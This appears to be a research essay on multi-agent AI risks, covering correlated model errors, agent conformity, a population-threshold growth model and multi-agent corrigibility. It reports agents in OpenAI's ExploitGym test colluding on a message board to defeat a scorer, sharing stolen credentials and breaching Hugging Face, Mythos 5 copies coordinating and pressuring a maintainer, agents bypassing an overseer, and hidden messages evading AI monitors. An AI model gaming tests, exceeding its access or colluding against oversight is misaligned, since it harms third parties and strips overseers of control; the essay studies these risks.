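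Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

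When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

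Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. If this pattern holds, firms that all buy the best available models will get similar mistakes even if they use different suppliers.

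Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and accurate models fail mostly on the hardest questions or on those with a faulty answer key. People taking the same test would presumably share wrong answers too. The 60% also differs from the ρ in the formula above, because it covers only cases where the models are already wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often they are wrong together.

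In a task closer to real use, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. With a single shared model, every firm would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get none. Using different models helped a great deal, but it still excluded far more applicants than independent rankings would. Some of the excluded applicants were no doubt poor fits, which the simulation didn't take into account. The newest models dated from 2024, so the figures may differ for current ones.

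Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. An AI monitor might overlook another AI system's errors for the same reason, especially if both come from the same developer.

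### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests to AI have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them score the similarity of any two answers, up to a maximum of 1.

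Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

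Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison makes almost any set of answers look alike. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They found that even answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. For example, an answer that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief could easily score that high.

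Part of the effect remained, because Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of their pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that only 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original study was wrong to describe the answers as forming two groups. In answers from 43 of that study's models, 90% used the river metaphor and only about 3% mentioned weaving, which is less variety than the description implied.

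Time as a river is also among the oldest human metaphors, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither team had a usable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. However, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

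### Copies of Claude in a shared environment

Similar actions may be harmful, unlike similar metaphors, which mostly are not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked in shared environments. Some experiments tested teamwork or conflict, while others showed how alike the agents' choices were.

In one experiment, 30 agents began building a game together at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler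 that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Conformity can be harmful when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. Asking more often is sensible for one agent trying to get its own job done, but when all the agents do it, hardly any jobs get through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

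The evidence for conformity is suggestive but limited. Anthropic reports these results as examples, without saying how often similar experiments turned out differently, and the queue figures come from a single run. Anthropic did not test human groups on the same tasks, although it expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The queue result is especially uncertain because a mixed group of agents, or a group of people, might also have flooded the queue. Repeating the experiment with models from several developers would help show how much of the failure came from the agents' similarity.

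Anthropic's agents were also far more alike than most real ones are. They all ran on Claude models, often with the same instructions. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. But agents' contexts vary less when everyone is reacting to the same event, such as a bank failure or a popular website going down, and that is when identical reactions could do the most harm.

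### When sharing a model is better

When many deployments share a model, its developer can fix a fault for all of them at once. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it restored the old one for all of ChatGPT's users in about a day. If five hundred developers had each released a model with the same fault, each would have had to find and fix it separately, and some would never have done so. But a shared model also spreads a fault to everyone who uses it, so the benefit depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem and how much damage occurs before then.

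A shared model may also be better. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms found the best candidates when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their accuracy outweighed this. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model.

Applicants who found a job, however, got one they liked better when firms shared a single model. The people at the top of the model's list could choose among many offers. Sharing also reduced the benefit of sending out dozens of applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random. Sharing therefore helped people who lacked the time to apply widely, even though it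 left more applicants without any interviews.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can contain variety. In its simulations, firms did best when they all used one ranking that combined many algorithms. They did almost as well when each used its own algorithm, and worst when they all used a single ordinary one. The combined ranking did well because it drew on many independent estimates of each candidate. It would lose much of that advantage if the algorithms made the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models tend to do.

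*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

These studies of hiring mostly measure average outcomes, which is reasonable when each bad hire does separate damage. The average is a poorer guide when failures do more harm by happening together. Suppose the thousand firms replaced their independent systems with a shared model that cut each firm's failures by 90%, to one day in a thousand. With a correlation of 0.3, in the simple case described earlier, all thousand would fail on the same day about once every nine years. Firms that write advertisements would be better off with the shared model, but hospitals that rely on one another to take patients in an emergency could be much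 worse off.

Firms can also reduce the correlation by varying the instructions they give the same model. In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues varied how they asked 15 models for metaphors, for example by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so different instructions may only spread a model's answers more evenly over the same few ideas. Serious errors are also very different from metaphors, and might persist when the instructions change.

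### How concentrated is the market?

The size of the risk depends partly on how many deployments use each model, and the available figures give only a rough idea of this. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure measures its reach among individuals, not which models banks or hospitals use inside software bought from other companies.

Older figures on hiring and college enrolment software suggest that a few vendors can reach a large part of an industry. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 statement by HireVue, which sells hiring software, that 700 companies used its products, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. They also cite a 2021 analysis that counted only five to ten prominent vendors of the algorithms American colleges use to manage enrolment. Both figures predate ChatGPT, and a vendor may adapt its software for each customer. By contrast, one Hugging Face leaderboard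 listed more than 2,000 language models by 2025, but many models share a developer or an architecture, so the length of the list is weak evidence of variety.

A better measure would be the probability C that two randomly chosen deployments use the same model. Economists calculate it by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results, and call it the Herfindahl index. If errors have a correlation of ρ_s between deployments of the same model and ρ_d between deployments of different models, the average correlation across the market is about

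ρ = Cρ_s + (1 − C)ρ_d

Suppose that ρ_s is 0.3 and ρ_d is 0.1. If the thousand firms all use one model, the standard deviation of the share that fails is 5.5 percentage points, as before. It falls to 4.1 points with three equally popular models and to 3.5 with ten. Even if every firm used a different model, it would still be 3.2 points, about ten times what it would be if errors were independent.

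## Can a population of agents do what no single agent can?

Similar agents can fail together, as Anthropic's did when they flooded a job queue. Agents that communicate may also be able to do something as a group that none of them could do alone, which Goemans and colleagues call collective capability. But many agents can outperform one for reasons that have little to do with working together.

A population of agents can do more than a single agent partly because it uses more computation. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, at least one of 45 agents that never communicate will complete it 90% of the time. A single agent with 45 attempts would do just as well. Division of labour, by contrast, depends on how the agents organise themselves. Agents that split up a search don't look in the same place twice, and each can build tools for its own part. Agents can also share discoveries, so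 that each starts from what the others have found.

A group of agents can be much more likely to complete a task if its members share their progress. In a hypothetical task with three steps, each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, and each of 45 agents gets three attempts. An agent working alone has to succeed every time, so its chance of finishing is 0.1%, and the chance that any of the 45 finishes is about 4%. If every agent can build on a step as soon as one of them completes it, the chance rises to about 97%.

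However, one agent with all 135 attempts and a record of its progress would almost certainly finish too. It would need about 30 attempts in a row, while the group needs three rounds, so the group's advantage here is speed. To show that a group can do something no single agent can, researchers have to give the single agent the same total computation, or find a benefit that more computation can't provide.

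### Anthropic's search for software flaws

Anthropic made roughly this comparison. It asked 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and all could post to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one which section of code to search.

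The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the coordinating agents also used more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write (27 million compared with 6.5 million). The coordinating agents found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

Much of the remaining gap came from where the agents searched. The independent agents had to search each project's core code, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core, the coordinating agents found roughly five per million tokens and the independent agents roughly three, which Anthropic describes as comparable. Chance could account for much of that difference, since one group found only 21 flaws. But the coordinating agents' 27 million tokens include those they used outside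 the core, so their rate within it was probably higher than five per million.

The coordinating agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, though that overlap is more than half of the independent agents' total. The coordinating agents missed the other nine despite using four times as many tokens, which is a reason to run both kinds of search.

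The group's clearest contribution was deciding where to look. Its members built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to the places where flaws seemed easiest to find. The independent agents also had different tasks, but people had chosen those for them. Anthropic's comparison didn't include a single agent with the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens, which might also have found where the easy flaws were. The choice of model also seems to have mattered a great deal, since coordinating agents running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

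Coordination may help more in attacks on live systems than it did in this search. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent can find a flaw in one piece of code by itself. An attacker may instead have to combine weaknesses from several places before the defenders respond. Anderson adds that current models seldom connect findings from different fields unless prompted, and a message from another agent could be that prompt.

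### Eighty agents building one game

In the search for flaws, one agent's mistake did little harm to the others' work. The work of building a large program is harder to divide among agents, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and a change took effect only when an agent merged it into the main version.

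Older models did worse as the groups grew. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of changes that the agents merged fell steeply between 10 and 80 agents, so much of the extra computation was wasted.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared code. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference. All of the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that people couldn't follow.

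A group's results therefore depend heavily on how much its members rely on one another's work. Forty-five agents looking for separate flaws can all be useful, while 80 agents editing the same program may spend their time undoing one another's changes. Better models seem to be reducing this problem, but there is no sign in the games that a large group can yet make something that no single member could.

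### How a population could reach a threshold

Anthropic fixed the number of agents in each experiment, but an agent that could take over computers and start new agents on them would change the size of its own group. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when such a population would shrink and when it would grow out of control. Each member of the population is called a unit, defined as an active AI system that can help add further units. A copy of a model's weights counts only once it is running and taking part.

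Start with units that work alone. There are N of them, and in each period of length τ every unit tries to add others, with a probability q of success. A successful attempt adds κ units on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budgets run out. The population then changes at the rate dN/dt, where

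τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. Additions and losses are both proportional to N, so a thousand units that can't replace themselves will shrink in number just as ten would.

Now suppose that all the units work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κ units for every existing one:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ. Since p(N) can rise with N, a population may shrink when it is small but grow when it is large, even if its units are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

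To work out p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each additional level of the tree multiplies the work by B and resolves a constant share of the cases that are still unsolved. The chance of failure falls as e^(−ρd) with depth d, while the work grows as B^d. Failure therefore falls in proportion to the work raised to the power −β, where β = ρ/ln B. If the useful work is proportional to the number of units, then

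p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance of success that testers measured with a group of size N_ref. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain, because it sets how much additional units help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their main example, a laboratory tests up to 16 units and finds that a joint attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose that κ is 1, so a success doubles the population before losses, and that μ is 0.2. The 16 units then shrink by an average of 10% per period, which looks safe. With β at 0.035, doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of its failures. Even so,

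N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A population of 1,000 would grow by about 2% per period. The laboratory's own test would give no warning of this, much as the Millennium Bridge would have passed a trial with a hundred walkers.

### What the threshold depends on

Small changes to the inputs move the threshold a long way. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
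|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain β of 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| Collaboration gain β of 0.069 | about 90 |
| Population loses 15% of its units per period | about 80 |
| Population loses 25% of its units per period | about 2,900 |
| Useful work grows as N^0.72 | about 1,700 |

The two alternative values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka found when they fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had to produce working exploits for known software flaws. On a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.113 and 0.328, so extra agents helped much more than they did with exploits. Each fit uses only three group sizes, so many other curves would pass close to the same points. Neither test measured whether agents could add new agents.

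The threshold also depends on the assumption that larger groups do more useful work. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. But Anthropic's older models interfered with one another in groups of only 80. In a version of Crawley and Tanaka's model where useful work levels off in large groups, the threshold rises to about 550, and if β is below about 0.026 there is no threshold because every population shrinks. In a version where crowding makes large groups less effective, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

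The most doubtful assumption is probably that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the existing population. That could happen if one discovery lets every unit set up another. But if each success gave the group access to 50 computers, however many units it had, additions could never exceed 50 per period, while losses would keep rising with N. With a loss rate of 20%, the average population could not stay above 250, and there would be no takeoff. Larger populations may also lose a greater share of their units because defenders notice them more easily.

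The equations describe averages, but a joint attempt either succeeds or fails. In the example, a population at the threshold of 463 has an 80% chance of shrinking to about 370 in the next period and a 20% chance of growing to about 830. Staying below the threshold would not guarantee safety, because a population of 300 would have a 19% chance of growing to 540 in a single period.

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and say that it is not an exact prediction. It gives a reason to measure how success changes with group size, though it does not establish that any existing population of agents is close to a threshold. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

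### The patchwork hypothesis

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the mix of AI models and tools stays the same as the population grows. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on groups whose members differ. Its "patchwork" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work that people can do, might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, without any single agent having to be generally intelligent.

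For example, one agent might be good at finding customers, another at writing software and a third at handling payments. Together they could run a business that none of them could run alone. Such a patchwork might need only a few agents, and it could suddenly gain an ability when an agent with a missing skill joined. Counting agents would therefore be a poor way to anticipate a patchwork, although it would be essential for a population near a threshold. The patchwork is also closer to wide deployment, where agents come from different companies and nobody has built or tested the whole.

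The hypothesis is less persuasive if each agent already runs on a model that can do all of these jobs. Such agents would gain little from combining skills, but they could still gain from combining access, since one may have a company's data, another a bank account and a third permission to change a website. Anthropic's experiments test little of this because the agents in each group ran on the same model and had much the same tools. They do suggest that capable agents don't necessarily work well together when put in contact.

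### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents organising themselves began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found one another, and some attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

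Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that others were using the same internal service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

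Most of the discussion was about cheating. The agents were trying to get the automatic scorer to accept answers they had not obtained in the required way, and they expected it to read the record of their work and disqualify them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, after a misreading of a research paper had spread among them.

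The agents developed a rough organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while that agent was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents set up mailboxes, named owners for shared tools and agreed on ways to pause or veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to sign messages cryptographically.

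On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The agents targeted Hugging Face's private data because it might contain clues about the scorer. When one of them made a breakthrough the next morning, hundreds left their other projects to join, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

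### What the group added

A single agent could not have done some of what the group did, even with more computing time. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't see how the scorer worked. The message board let an agent arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked ruining their own tasks in experiments to help the rest. Some volunteered, and others gave in after "recruiter" agents pressed them. About half a dozen other agents helped with one such experiment, which revealed part of the command that started the scorer. This is the clearest example of a group doing what a single agent could not, because a lone agent would have lost the result along with its run.

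The group's contribution to the attack itself is harder to judge. The same agent found the credentials and made the first breakthrough, and with enough time a lone agent might have continued the attack. Sharing discoveries clearly made the attack broader and faster, because other agents could reproduce them within hours and work on different parts of Hugging Face's systems at once. Anderson thinks the agents might have failed without sharing.

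Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they say this is hard to know without further experiments and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another wrongly predicted a wave of system resets from very little evidence and told a whole team to prepare for it.

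The missing comparison is a run with the same models, tasks and budgets in which the agents cannot communicate. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR would also like tests that remove parts of the training data to measure what each contributed.

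### What remains disputed

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The second account gives the agents a stronger reason to cooperate, because information about the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, while a stolen answer might help only the agent that took it.

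It is also unclear whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson argues that it did, since some agents justified continuing the attack by saying their peers were doing it. But he notes that agents seldom found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been the most willing from the start. Of 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, which fits either explanation.

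Training probably also contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. When it later reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels without permission, and that the more serious cases had become much more common as training went on. At least part of this group behaviour was therefore a tendency of the individual model. A test of one agent might have revealed it if the testers had left messages from other agents for it to find.

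The evidence has limits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark.

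### How far this applies to agents in public use

All of the agents belonged to one developer, OpenAI, and nearly all ran on a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover the test, and OpenAI estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Other security tools were running, and on 27 June one raised an alert about an earlier group of agents that was also using a message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.

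In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents can become more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when they run with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But people who build their own scaffolds may not include the same protections. The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate, because they shared a model, a goal and often the same impossible task. Agents working for rival companies would have less to gain from helping one another.

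A smaller case came from cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on in August 2026. According to Anderson, copies of the model in separate test runs used public code repositories to coordinate, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The model also put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of OpenAI's agents. The case makes it less likely that the behaviour is specific to OpenAI's training, but these agents were also copies of one model in a test of hacking ability. Neither case shows how often agents with different owners would start working together.

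## Why can agents that behave well alone fail together?

A group of agents can cause harm even if no member breaks a rule or tries to work with the others. A test of one agent keeps its surroundings fixed, but a deployed agent's surroundings include other agents that also act. A safety property that holds for each agent alone may therefore not hold for the group.

Suppose a small hospital has two night doctors and must always have at least one of them on duty. Each doctor has an AI agent that handles requests for leave. The agent checks the rota and approves a night off only if the other doctor is working. Either agent would pass every test in which nothing else changed the rota while it worked. But if both doctors ask for the same night off and their agents check the rota at the same moment, each agent sees that the other doctor is on duty and approves the request, and the hospital has no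 doctor that night.

If each doctor independently asks for leave on one night in twenty, and the agents process the requests at the same time, this happens on one night in 400, or slightly less than once a year. More training for either agent would not obviously help, since both followed the rule correctly. A lock that lets only one agent change the rota at a time would solve the problem, but the lock is part of the rota software, not of either agent.

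Some safety properties of individual agents carry over to the group. If neither agent has any way to open patients' records, the two together can't open them either. It is harder to tell whether properties that depend on an agent's choices carry over, because an agent may choose differently when it expects others to act.

### Two agents that would each accept an off switch

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave a reason to expect corrigibility from an agent that is unsure what people want. The agent can act at once, ask a person first, or switch itself off. If it asks, the person can stop a harmful action and allow a useful one. If the person never makes mistakes, asking is at least as good as acting, and better whenever the action might do harm.

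Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examined what happens when the person does make mistakes and a second agent is present. Let u be the true value of an action, which the person knows and the agent doesn't. The person approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means a more erratic person. The agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It prefers to ask as long as

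|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An uncertain agent gains more from the person's knowledge, so a larger σ favours asking. A confident agent, or one with an erratic overseer, expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than their knowledge does good. If σ and β are both 1, the agent asks whenever μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the researchers' example, two agents at the same firm each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it for good. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the firm's profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. If only one campaign runs, each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own or a loss of 0.48 from the other's. The table gives the profit each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

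| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone. If the other campaign isn't running, an agent's expected profit is 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching. But if both agents plan to ask, Agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, for 0.10 instead of 0.03. Once both launch, neither gains by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in which neither agent chooses at random. The manager has lost control of both campaigns, and both agents expect less profit than if they had both asked.

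The agents launch without asking because asking would let the manager run only the other campaign. Each agent expects that choice to lose money, and the manager sometimes makes mistakes.

The margin between 0.49 and 0.48 is so thin that the example might look contrived. Agrawal and colleagues also derive a general condition, however, and it shows that the thin margin isn't essential. When agent 2 launches, what matters to agent 1 is the amount its own campaign would add:

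z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Here f is the profit when both campaigns run. Agent 1 asks only if z passes the test previously applied to u. In the example, z is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is well above the limit of half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 does not ask. The same calculation shows that launching together remains an equilibrium for less confident agents if each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much.

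If the profits simply added up, z would equal u₁. Agent 2's campaign would add the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it couldn't affect agent 1's choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, however many there are. Even a small interaction can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a μ of 0.4 acts as if μ were 0.55 when the other launches, and it stops asking. An agent with a μ of 0.1 would still ask, so a small interaction matters mainly for agents already close to the limit.

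Apart from the proof about profits that add up, the analysis covers only two agents with one overseer. The agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs but don't revise their own. Communication could help if the agents used it to agree to ask, or make things worse if they misled each other. The most important assumption may be that an agent can launch a campaign without the manager's approval. If the advertising software required that approval, neither agent could pre-empt the other. The overseer matters too, because an agent has no incentive to ask a person whom it expects to choose the worst option, as Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop show in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025).

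An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes a simpler illustration with two overseers. Two nations' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables, and each can respond immediately or wait for its government. If both wait, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one in three. Below that, it does better by acting, although both nations would be better off if both systems waited. These systems could reach the good outcome just by trusting each other to wait, whereas trust alone would not be enough for the advertising agents.

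### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together, as the hospital's agents did. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers move right to make way for emergency vehicles, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. Each version would have driven well among others trained on the same rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the extra training failed in only 2 of 40.

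Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the best one prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as when pricing agents jointly keep prices high. Collusion could also defeat safety measures that rely on one AI system checking another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable AI overseer 26% of the time.

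The categories are useful but sometimes hard to apply. The advertising agents, for example, receive the same profit, which suggests miscoordination, but they disagree so strongly about how to earn it that they behave like agents in conflict.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven overlapping risk factors that can lead to these failures, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Most of the examples in this table are hypothetical.

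| Risk factor | How it can cause failure | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may conceal them | A seller's agent knows about a car's faults, but the buyer's agent doesn't |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or connection alters the whole group's behaviour | One agent's false summary passes through several others and into a company's accounts |
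| Selection pressures | Developers and users favour agents with harmful traits | Customers keep the negotiating agents that bluff most successfully |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | Navigation agents all switch to an empty road, jam it and switch back |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Two nations' cyber-defence systems would both wait, but neither can prove it |
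| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | OpenAI's agents learned about a test's scorer in a way that no lone agent could |
| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents gives attackers new opportunities | An agent under an attacker's influence misleads others that trust it |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, because those come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may pursue their goals more effectively.

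### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested conflict between agents by asking three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and no agent knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model and watched each group for four hours. It had seen similar conflicts in real use.

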